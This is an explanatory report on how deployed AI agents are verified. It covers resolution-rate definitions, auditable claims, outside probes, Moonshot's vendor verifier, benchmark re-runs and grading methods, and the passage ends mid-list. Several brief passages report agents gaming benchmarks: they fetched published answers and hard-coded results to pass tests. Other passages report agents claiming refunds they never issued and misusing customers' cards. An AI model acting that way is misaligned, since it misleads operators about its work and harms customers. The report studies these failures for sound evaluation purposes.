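# Verifying deployed AI agents: how accuracy, responsiveness and reliability are measured

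## What does it mean to verify a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. These are functions that look up or change something, for example by searching an order database, sending an email or paying a refund. There is no agreed definition more precise than this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both describe a system that acts, so besides writing something wrong, as a chatbot might, an agent can make mistakes such as paying the wrong person.

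Companies that run AI agents for real users publish figures on how well the agents work. Verifying an agent means checking those figures against evidence. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The operator, the company that runs the agent, might advertise that it resolves 95% of requests, starts replying within three seconds and is available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

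These figures describe different properties. Accuracy is the share of requests the agent handles correctly, under a stated rule for what counts as correct. Responsiveness is the time a customer waits between sending a message and a stated event, such as the first words of an answer. Availability is the share of a stated period in which the agent can take a request and act on it. Reliability is broader. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the word for dependable performance of the intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. The shop has made no claim about reliability, though a customer who reads its advertisement might well think it has.

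### One agent, several resolution rates

The shop's figures can't be judged true or false until their terms are defined, starting with "resolves". The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its customer-service agent, Fin, so it has had to define an outcome. A resolution counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, and 24 hours of silence is enough. A customer who gives up in frustration after an answer therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Silence after a clarifying question does not count. Zendesk, a competitor, has described a stricter rule for its conversation bots, which requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the reply was relevant.

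A vendor can also change the formula while the agent stays the same. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "contained" resolutions, which the agent handled with no human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Until 18 May 2026 only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate, but since then both kinds have counted. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 conversations end as verified resolutions and 200 as contained ones. The old formula gives 60% and the new one 80%, although the customers' experience is the same. Zendesk warned its customers to expect a rise, and it still bills only for verified resolutions. But it also recalculated up to two years of past conversations using the new definitions, so a buyer who looks only at the dashboard's history may see no jump.

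The resolution rate also depends on which requests are counted. An agent that resolves 900 of 1,000 requests has a rate of 90%. If the operator excludes 53 of the failures as spam, off-topic or abandoned, the rate rises to 95%. Some of those exclusions may be fair, so the rule for them has to be set before anyone sees the result.

Regulators already require evidence for accuracy claims about a much simpler product, a detector of AI-written text. In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate when independent tests found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's final order bars the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

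The shop's other two figures have the same gaps. "Starts replying" could mean an automatic "One moment, please" or the first words of a real answer, and three seconds could be an average or a limit that nearly every message meets. The agent might count as available whenever the chat window opens, even if the refund tool behind it fails. If the 99.9% is measured over a year, with no monthly limit, a single outage could last almost nine hours.

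Here is one way to turn the advertisement into something a tester could check. Other versions would be just as legitimate and would give different numbers.

| Advertised | A checkable version | Records, and who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves 95% of requests | Of all conversations about orders that customers opened in September 2026, at least 95% ended in the outcome that version 7 of the refund policy prescribes, with no further contact about the same problem within seven days | List of conversations (the chat provider); refunds (the payment processor); repeat contacts (the shop's help desk) |
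| Starts replying within three seconds | For at least 99% of customer messages in September, the first words of a real answer arrived within three seconds of sending | Message timings (the chat provider), with an outside tester's own timings as a check |
| Available 99.9% of the time | A tester sent one request a minute throughout September, and at least 99.9% of them got an answer that required a working order lookup | Test log (the outside tester) |

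The last row relies on outside probes, which are test requests sent to the agent through the same interface its users have. Other services read its logs from inside the operator's systems.

### What a checkable claim has to name

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, make this kind of rewriting into a definition. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

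- the policy that the agent is supposed to meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The claim "our agent is safe" fails this definition even before anyone examines the logs. The definition takes its structure from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner first asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if there is a single authenticated violation, supported if evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one conformed, and undecidable otherwise. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record.

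In an example they constructed for teaching, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway logs the delivery. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the missing approval contradicts the firm's claim, whatever the user meant by clicking.

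Auditors of company accounts would recognise all of this, but Zhao and colleagues add three conditions because an agent often writes the only record of what it did. The first is coverage, which requires a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes and that can reveal every relevant action. The payment processor's list of refunds could do this for the shop. The second is authorization, which requires approval of the action's particular details. A click on "OK" in the agent's own window does not show that a person approved $180 to this card. The third is that completeness must be checked separately from integrity. Digital signatures and chained logs, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, can expose later edits but not actions that were never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, in which a chained log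 inside the agent's own software flagged none and a log outside it flagged all 28.

They also prove that support is impossible without these conditions, under an explicit model of who can write what. Suppose the agent's log lists two refunds, both with valid approval. Those may have been the only refunds, or there may have been a third, without approval, that the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". One well-documented exception can therefore contradict a claim, while supporting a claim takes independent evidence about everything the agent did.

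Not all of this carries over to the shop's percentages. One bad refund disproves "every refund follows the policy" but not a claim about "95% of requests", so checking a percentage requires a rule for how many failures would disprove it. It also requires a sampling rule if nobody grades every conversation, and Zhao and colleagues don't cover sampling. Their model assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invent them. That assumption matters little when the question is whether violations occurred, but invented successes would raise a resolution rate. They also haven't tested the method on a running agent. The coverage condition does carry over, and I expect it to matter most in practice, because without an independent list of requests, nobody could detect the 53 missing failures from the earlier example.

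Zhao and colleagues apply the approach to six common claims. The one closest to a performance figure is "our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", meaning configurations that grant an agent more permissions than its task needs. To verify it, they ask for the exact version tested, a rerun with every software version fixed, and a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source. They show why the baselines matter with a benchmark of 1,187 configurations from six sources. A combination of five detection rules has an overall F1 score of 0.654 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it), while flagging every configuration as over-privileged scores 0.601. The rules' score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961 across sources, and on two of the six it is slightly lower than the score for flagging everything. Even if the claim passed all these checks, the rules might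 not work in a new deployment.

### Why the deployment is the thing to test

Another of the six claims is "the deployed agent is the one we documented". The evidence for it is that identifiers in the records of actual runs match the versions in force of the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as an approval step. A model name alone is not enough, because an agent with read-only access in a sealed test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). The vendor can document what the product is able to do, but the operator's configuration determines what a given instance can access.

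So the object of a test is a deployment: one agent as it runs for real users, in a given configuration at a given time. Hsu and colleagues list what identifies it, at a minimum:

- the model and its version;
- the harness, which is the software around the model (instructions, memory, settings, limits), and its policy configuration;
- the catalogue of tools, here order lookup and refunds;
- the credentials and roles, which decide how large a refund the agent's account can issue;
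- the operating environment, including the service that hosts the model;
- the accountable owner;
- the time at which this configuration was in force.

If several agents work together, the list also includes how they connect, who may delegate what to whom, and how credentials pass between them.

I would add the documents the agent reads. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, even though no component has failed on its own. The refund agent could make a similar mistake if last year's returns policy were still in the shop's help centre.

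Hsu and colleagues also tie any claim of reliability to a scope, which they write as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C) for a deployment D. T is how autonomously the agent works, O is the domain it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain it. The shop's agent, for example, might issue refunds without prior approval (T) on questions about existing orders (O), to the original card (A⁺) but never to a new account (A⁻), under a hard limit in the payment software (C). Each part can fail a test. If the agent turns out to have permission to pay new accounts, the claim about its actions is false even if it has never paid one.

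Operators adjust prompts and tools all the time, so this could make evidence expire almost at once. Pan and colleagues accept much of this concern, and want operators to document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into those that void the evidence, those that call for partial retesting and those with no effect on the claim. Sorting them correctly will often be hard, since a small edit to the instructions may change how the agent treats unrelated requests.

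### Benchmarks, monitoring and formal proof

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), an international standard for bodies that check claims, uses "verification" to mean checking whether a claim about past events is true, and "validation" to mean checking whether a claim about future use is plausible. A company can verify that its agent resolved 95% of requests in September, but it can only validate the claim a buyer cares about, that the agent will resolve 95% of the buyer's requests. The standard also permits a company to verify its own claims, so a claim can be called "verified" even if no outsider has checked it.

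People use the term "verification" in different ways. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines verification as checking whether a system meets its specifications and validation as checking whether it suits its intended use. It treats testing as one of many evaluation methods. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on these definitions, along with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

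Benchmarking has a different purpose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which developers mostly use to compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and adds that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A good score on customer-service tasks is some evidence that the model could run a refund desk, but it contains no information about the shop's refund limit, its help-centre articles or what happened in September. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), evaluators of a model often ask whether an output is correct, while evaluators of an agent must ask whether the system behaved correctly over time. An agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average performance is strong.

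Monitoring is closer to verification, because it deals with the real deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Two of its six categories match the shop's claims: functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. The shop's operator would do both anyway to find and fix faults. It doesn't need a fixed claim for that, and it can change what it measures from week to week. A verifier can use the resulting data, but has to ask who wrote the records and what might be missing.

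A formal proof would be stronger than any of these. In software engineering, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. NIST considers this generally infeasible for large models and expects evaluations to yield tendencies or likelihoods instead. (The proofs by Zhao and colleagues concern what records can establish, not how the agent behaves.) Engineers may still be able to prove some properties of parts of the harness. For example, if ordinary code rejects every refund above $200 before it reaches the payment processor, they may be able to prove that no single refund exceeds the limit, whatever the model outputs. The proof would not show that a customer who received a $150 refund was owed one.

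## How do verification services test an agent?

Most verification services automate the same cycle. They put an agent in a situation, send it a request, record what it does, grade the result and repeat. A single check of the shop's refund agent shows how many things have to go right for the grade to be meaningful.

### One check of the refund agent

The tester begins with a scenario that has one right outcome. Suppose a customer received a $60 pair of shoes 12 days ago and wants a refund because they don't fit. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, so the agent should issue one refund of $60 to the original card. A correct agent will fail if the tester has misread the policy, and a pass is little evidence of the agent's ability if it has seen the scenario before. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of prior exposure, found while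 re-running published benchmarks. One harness supplied with TAU-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service, included test cases among the worked examples in its instructions. The researchers noticed only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw the results out.

Next, the tester creates the order in the shop's database. The first run leaves a refund on the order, so unless the tester resets the data, the right answer in the second run is that the customer has already been refunded. On a live deployment, the tester usually can't reset the data and needs a new test order for each run, along with a payment account that moves no real money. The test environment can also fail. On three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure,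 but a tester who doesn't check for obstacles will attribute all of these failures to the agent.

The request then has to reach the agent the way a customer's message would. The shop's website may refuse an automated client, and a badly configured test may reach the web server but not the agent. AgentStatus' *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026) describes such a case from a comparison of seven tools. AgentStatus sells a rival product, so it has an interest in the outcome. By default, the monitoring tool Checkly sent the test agent an empty request of a type that the agent doesn't accept, so no language model received a question. AgentStatus writes that the dashboard stayed green, but also that the check required a success code and the server returned an error code, which should have turned the dashboard red.

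The tester records the reply, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the time of each event. A reply such as "I've refunded your $60" counts as a success only if the payment processor has a matching refund. Records can go missing without warning. Langfuse, which collects traces, dropped all the traces from AgentStatus's test agent until the testers added a setting they had overlooked in the documentation. Datadog's monitoring tool keeps the text of a reply only when a test fails, so nobody can later check the replies that passed.

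A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then compares the record with the expected outcome. The result depends heavily on the grading rule, as a test by AgentStatus showed. AgentStatus scripted an agent to answer that the capital of France is Berlin and had Datadog question it from 28 locations. All 28 checks failed under the rule "the reply contains Paris". When AgentStatus changed "Paris" to "Berlin" in the rule, the same wrong answer passed all 28 checks, so testing from many locations did not make the grade correct.

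An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the service combines many runs into a success rate. As with the shop's resolution rate, the result depends on which requests count. If an agent completes 85 of 100 requests, fails 5 and never receives the other 10, a useful report gives both its success rate for all the requests callers sent (85%) and its success rate for the requests it received (94%).

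The service also needs a rule for raising an alert. Alerting after every failure will produce many false alarms, while waiting for three failures in a row delays the real ones. The service can also miss short outages if it tests too rarely. The sample code in AgentStatus' *Agent Status SDK* checks a support bot once an hour. Hourly checks would miss a 43-minute outage about 28% of the time, even though an outage that long would use up all the downtime that a 99.9% availability claim allows in a month.

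Finally, the service publishes a result, ideally with the scenarios, the dates, the version of the agent and the number of runs it excluded. Publishing the scenarios lets other people repeat the test, but it also lets the operator tune the agent to pass those scenarios.

### What each kind of service can see

Services differ mainly in which parts of this cycle they control. Each approach would find some faults in the refund agent and miss others.

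| Approach | What the tester has | A fault it can find | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probes | Replies and their timing | The chat refuses customers in some countries | The agent promises a refund but never issues it |
| Comparison with a reference | Two sets of responses to the same requests | The company hosting the model loses tool calls | A mistake that the reference makes too |
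| Re-running a benchmark | Full control of tasks, data and tools | The agent breaks a written policy under pressure from a customer | An outdated article in the shop's own help centre |
| Reading traces | Messages and tool calls from real conversations | The agent refunds $600 and tells the customer $60 | Customers whose messages never arrived |

An outside tester with more access can close some of these gaps. For example, if the tester uses their own card for the test order, the card statement will show whether the refund arrived.

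### Probes from outside

AgentStatus, a product of Carmel Labs, sends test messages to agents from consumer devices on home internet connections, so the agent's operator doesn't have to install anything. According to AgentStatus, it checks whether the agent responds, asks questions with known answers, makes requests that should trigger particular tools, and holds multi-turn conversations. If the agent streams its reply in pieces, the service measures how long the first piece takes to arrive and checks that the stream finishes. The model judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

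Some probes use home connections because many websites treat traffic from data centres as bots. AgentStatus claims block rates of 74% for data centres and 23% for home connections across 6,228 agents. If those figures are roughly right, a probe from a cloud server is a poor stand-in for the shop's customers, and even home probes would be blocked often enough to distort a success rate.

AgentStatus' *March 2026 Agent Reliability Report* (2026) describes about 4.5 million tests of 6,259 agents. It concludes that over half of the agents were always online, while 89% gave wrong answers. Of the 1.1 million tests with a full verdict, 0.8% counted as "UP", meaning the agent passed every check.

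These numbers don't support the headline. The 89% is a share of test results (989,088 out of 1,109,869), not of agents. The tables also contain a contradiction. No result had an evaluation pass rate of 25% or more, yet 8,628 results were "UP". Only 2,898 results went without an evaluation, so at least 5,730 of the "UP" results must have passed every check while passing fewer than a quarter of them. AgentStatus may use "pass rate" in a sense it doesn't explain.

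The questions may also have been unsuitable. AgentStatus tested these agents without their operators' permission, so it couldn't create a test order or check a shop's internal policy. A refund agent that declines to do arithmetic may be following its instructions, but the company argues in another article that any agent that can't answer "What is 2+2?" is broken. It reports that 56.8% of errors were refused requests and concedes that many of these may be bot detection working as intended. Another of its articles gives average uptime as 97.2%, or 84.8% when the meaning of the answers is also checked. Both figures are far above 0.8%, and the tests probably account for more of the difference than the agents do.

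AgentStatus also gives inconsistent figures for its size. A single page mentions both 70 countries and 43. Elsewhere it claims more than 106 countries and 22 million checks, while its *Continuous user-side validation* gives more than 30 countries and 18 million checks. Some of these pages may be older than others, which could explain the differences between pages but not the two figures on the same page.

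AgentStatus is more careful about what an outside test can detect in principle, and separates agents that contradict themselves from agents that are consistently wrong. If the refund agent tells one customer that the return window is 30 days and another that it is 60, and the same terms apply to both orders, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and the idea dates from 1998. A tester can reword a question and expect the same answer, or change a detail that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, raising the price of the shoes shouldn't lower the refund.

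An agent that tells every customer "60 days" would pass all of these tests. AgentStatus admits this and adds that nobody can catch such an agent from outside without a source of truth. The shop could provide one by giving the tester its refund policy. A service that tests thousands of agents uninvited has no such document for most of them.

The newer AgentStatus home page mostly describes tests of customers' tools. The service starts coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, sends each one the same request and records which of the customer's tools it called. Because the service runs the agents itself, it can record tool calls that an ordinary outside probe can't detect.

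### Comparison with a reference

A model may also behave differently depending on who hosts it, which is a problem for operators who build on somebody else's model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with suitable hardware can serve them. After users complained about faulty tool calls, the company released *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

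Its main measure, trigger similarity, concerns whether the host's model decides to call a tool on the same requests as the reference. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the reference also made) with recall (the share of the reference's calls that the host also made). Suppose the reference calls a tool on 1,000 requests and the host on 950, and 900 requests are common to both. Then:

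- precision = 900 / 950 = 0.947
- recall = 900 / 1,000 = 0.900
- F1 = 2 × 900 / (950 + 1,000) = 0.92

The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments fit the declared format. If 931 of the 950 calls fit, schema accuracy is 98%. Neither measure tests whether a call was right. Suppose the reference looks up an order and the host's model issues a $600 refund on the same request. The two still agree on the trigger, and the refund call may fit the declared format.

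An F1 score of 0.92 is higher than Moonshot's service gets when one of its runs is compared with another. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a borderline request can trigger a tool call on one run and not on the next. Suppose a model always calls a tool on 600 requests and does so half the time on another 800. Each run produces about 1,000 calls, but two runs have only about 800 in common (the 600 certain ones and a quarter of the 800 uncertain ones). The F1 score between them is therefore about 0.80, even though the model hasn't changed.

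Moonshot measured this by running its official service several times. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average score was 76% and the lowest 75.81%, and Moonshot set the threshold for acceptable scores at 73%. For K2 0905, tested with a less random setting, the average was 84%, the lowest score 82.71% and the threshold 80%. Both thresholds are judgement calls, since Moonshot doesn't estimate how often a faithful host would miss them. In the results of 15 November 2025, the host NovitaAI scored 72.22% on K2 Thinking, so it would have passed a 72% threshold.

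The K2 Thinking threshold is also uncomfortably close to the score of a useless host that calls a tool on every request. The reference called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so such a host would have 100% recall and 49% precision, for an F1 score of 0.66. One host, Chutes, came close to doing this, calling tools on 3,657 requests and scoring 68%. A host that calls tools too often could still score well on schema accuracy. On K2 0905, Groq formatted all its calls correctly but had a trigger similarity of only 69.52%.

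Two research projects from 2026 address the harder problem of detecting when a host has secretly substituted another model. According to *AgentProv* (2026), tests that compare text can wrongly flag honest hosts, because instructions added by a host change the wording of answers. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools the models choose, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) compares text but allows for the range of legitimate ways to serve a model. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was at most 6.9%. When a host swapped the model on only 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 settings. Moonshot's thresholds, by contrast, start from the variation of a single service, so they may be too strict for an honest host with a slightly different setup.

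Moonshot also has a conflict of interest, since it sells the service it uses as the reference and the hosts are its competitors. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs as confirming that the official service is much better at calling tools. Moonshot has published 2,000 of its test requests, half of the total, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages them so that anyone can repeat the comparison. However, a host could tune its service to the published requests.

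Tool calls are only one thing that can go wrong at a host. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the K2.6 model in 2026. It has six checks:

- A settings check establishes that the host enforces the required sampling settings, which control how random the output is. A host has to pass this before the others begin.
- OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
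- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to find errors in how the host prepares them for the model.
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, requires long answers. These can expose memory faults, or damage from compressing the model, that short answers hide.
- The tool-call check measures trigger similarity and schema accuracy, as before.
- SWE-bench has the model work as an agent on real software problems. Moonshot hasn't released this check, because it depends on a special test environment.

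The settings check came first because Moonshot traced many of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong sampling settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes the check. For each of five settings, the tester sends one request with the required value, which the host should accept, and one with a wrong value, which it should reject. Only an explicit error rejecting the value counts as a rejection. Timeouts and server errors go into a separate tally, because otherwise an offline host would seem to reject every wrong setting.

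These requests take almost no compute, but a full pass took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is reasonable before a launch but far too slow for hourly monitoring.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A host can't tell from a low score alone what to repair. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the open-source model-serving program vLLM, describes in detail how one engineer worked back from a bad result. When the engineer ran the K2 verifier on vLLM, only 218 valid tool calls were produced, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. All three causes were outside the model's weights, in the software that converts a conversation into text for the model and the model's output back into tool calls.

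The most damaging fault was that the end of the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. Kimi's template could add the marker, but only through an option it didn't explicitly declare, and vLLM discards such options for security reasons. The engineer found this by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which made most of the failures disappear.

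Another fault involved empty messages. vLLM turned them into a small data structure, but the template was written for text and pasted the structure's code into the conversation. The remaining fault concerned the labels on tool calls. vLLM required a label such as "functions.search:2" and threw away the whole call when the model wrote "search:2" instead. The model was more likely to make this mistake if earlier messages contained labels in the wrong format. Moonshot's own service rewrites old labels before the model reads them, so its users never saw the problem.

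The engineer ran the verifier again after Moonshot updated the template. Trigger similarity was now 83.57%, above the 80% threshold, and the results table lists 1,007 valid calls (the accompanying text gives 971). But schema accuracy was only 76%. The model sometimes called a tool, such as an image generator, that was mentioned earlier in the conversation but wasn't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the current request, but vLLM had no equivalent.

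The reference in this comparison was therefore the model together with repairs and safeguards that vLLM lacked, so a host could fail even with exactly the right weights. In the refund shop, the same faults would make the agent look careless. The model could produce a correct refund call, but the software could discard it, and the customer would get no refund.

### Re-running benchmarks

An independent assessor can also run the agent on a benchmark instead of relying on the developer's score. Kapoor and colleagues did this for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, making 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Their test software can run any agent with a simple Python function that takes a task and returns a response. It spreads the runs across hundreds of virtual machines and logs every model call and its cost.

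Some of the results show that a benchmark score depends on more than the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how agents use websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. An operator who changes that setting after a test therefore can't assume the agent will still perform at least as well.

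The team also used a language model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents had found the published answers online instead of solving the task. Others had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On benchmarks of this kind, an agent usually scores zero for any failure, whether it declined to answer or misused a customer's card, although the difference would matter a great deal to a shop.

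Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* continues this work. It reports that incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common failure. It also finds that scores for safety and predictability rise almost everywhere once the researchers remove tasks with grading errors, which means some of the apparent failures were mistakes in the benchmark. An independent assessor who re-runs a faulty benchmark will reproduce its faults. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their response times may not represent ordinary use, because running hundreds of tasks at once can trigger limits on how many requests a model provider accepts.

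A few companies sell the same kind of test. One, listed on Product Hunt as *TAB Platform*, claims 299 benchmarks and 59 models and says it publishes every score, including failures. It charges $0.03 for a text test, $0.10 for one with tools and $0.25 for one in a browser. At those prices the tests are probably much shorter than the Princeton runs, though models have also become cheaper since 2025. The listing has three followers and no user reviews, so there is little evidence beyond the company's own description.

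TAB reaches the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under the same name. Unless TAB keeps the host and version constant, two of its scores for the same model may come from different deployments, neither of which would be the shop's own deployment.

### Reading traces from inside

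The remaining approach is to read the agent's traces. For the refund agent, a trace contains the order lookup, the refund call, the amount and the reply, so a tester can see whether the agent did what it told the customer. But someone or something still has to check whether the agent's answers are correct. When AgentStatus's scripted agent answered that the capital of France is Berlin, the tracing product Logfire recorded the exchange as successful. Every step had run without an error, and nothing in the trace marked the answer as false.

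Langfuse caught the false answer once the testers added GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 evaluated a sample of traces, and its result came minutes after the reply, too late to stop it. AgentStatus estimated from spot checks that GPT-4's judgments were correct 80–90% of the time.

Some newer products grade every live conversation. *The Agile Brand Guide* carried an announcement of one, *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality*, on 2 November 2026. Cyara, an established company that tests call centres and customer-service software, says that it scores every live call against the customer's own policies rather than the agent vendor's, raises an alert when an agent drifts, gets stuck in a loop or makes things up, and turns each failure into a new test. CMSWire's *Proving AI Agents are Ready for Customers*, the page for a webinar that Cyara presented, adds that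 an agent must pass these tests before its next release.

Grading every conversation means testing the agent on real customer conversations, so nobody has to guess which scenarios are typical, and it includes rare failures that a sample could miss. But it doesn't make the judge more accurate. If a judge is wrong about 10% of conversations, it will misgrade about 10,000 out of 100,000. Real conversations also come without a prepared right answer, so the judge needs access to the order and the policy to determine whether a refund was due. The scores cover only logged conversations, so the shop still needs the independent list that Zhao and colleagues call for.

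Who sells the grader also matters. 3CLogic makes voice agents, and in August 2026 it released a tool that scores every conversation those agents have. AAP's *3CLogic Releases AI Agent Evaluator to Automate QA and Scoring* includes the company's promise of "objective, auditable scores". The tool may well help an operator find faults, but 3CLogic built both the tool and the agents it grades. Cyara has no agent of its own to defend, though its income still comes from the companies whose agents it scores.

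As of December 2026, no outside study of the error rates of AgentStatus or Cyara appears to exist. A customer could run a small one by planting known faults, as AgentStatus did with its rivals. For example, the customer could feed a monitor 200 test conversations, 20 of which contain a wrong refund, and count how many of the 20 the monitor flags and how many of the other 180 it flags by mistake.

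## How is an agent's accuracy scored?

An agent's measured success rate can't be more accurate than the grader that produces it. A grader for the refund agent could examine the shop's records, the steps the agent took, the documents its statements are based on, or the whole conversation. Each approach accepts some bad runs and rejects some good ones, but different approaches tend to make mistakes on different runs.

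### Checking the record

The most direct way to grade an agent that changes records is to have a program inspect those records afterwards. For the $60 shoes, the program would check for exactly one refund, of $60, to the original card. τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton researchers re-ran, grades this way. The answer key for each task determines what the database should contain at the end, and a run fails if the final contents differ.

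An agent might reply, "I've refunded $60 to your original card", when the payment processor recorded a refund of $600. A grader that reads only the reply will pass the run, but a check of the processor's record will fail it. In one of the τ-bench runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined, an agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100.

An agent may also say it issued a refund when the record contains none. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. The agent claimed to have finished the job in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. It did so in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer also has tools and can see whether anything changed.

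A record check needs a correct answer prepared in advance, which live conversations lack. It also misses procedural errors. If the agent skips the identity check but happens to refund the right customer, the database looks the same as after a proper refund. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8–17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even though the final database was correct.

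### Comparing the steps

To detect a skipped identity check, a grader has to check the agent's steps. The strictest method compares every tool call with a reference path. Suppose the reference path for the shoe refund is to verify the customer's identity, look up the order by number, read the returns policy, issue the refund and send a confirmation. One customer has lost her order number. The agent verifies her identity, searches by email address, finds two orders, asks which one she means and follows the rest of the path. She gets the right refund and the agent breaks no rule, but the run fails at the second step because the reference path has no search by email.

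A less brittle grader requires a few essential steps and leaves the rest to the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader for a refund agent that requires calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. It also checks that the refund and the support ticket have the right status, limits the conversation to ten turns, and uses a model judge for qualities such as empathy. A shop would probably also want to require the identity check before the refund.

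Even a grader that checks only the outcome, not the steps taken to reach it, can reject a solution nobody expected. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. The airline might not count that as a success, and the task's designers had not settled the question.

### Checking claims against documents

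An agent can cause trouble without changing any record. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attributes the failure to the fact that no part of the system compared the chatbot's claims with the policy before customers saw them.

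NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a project to automate this kind of check. Despite the name, these probes are different from the outside probes that imitate users. They are model judges that run inside an agent's workflow, or on its finished output, and compare its claims with a set of documents that people have selected. NIST's test system takes a research question, searches the documents for relevant passages, writes a report with citations and then runs the probes on every citation. Each probe returns a verdict and an explanation, which go into an audit trail. Applied to the refund agent, the three demonstration probes would work roughly like this:

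- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim? "You have 60 days to return them" fails if the policy allows 30.
- Completeness: does the text convey the source's full message? "You can return shoes within 30 days" fails if the policy adds that they must be unworn.
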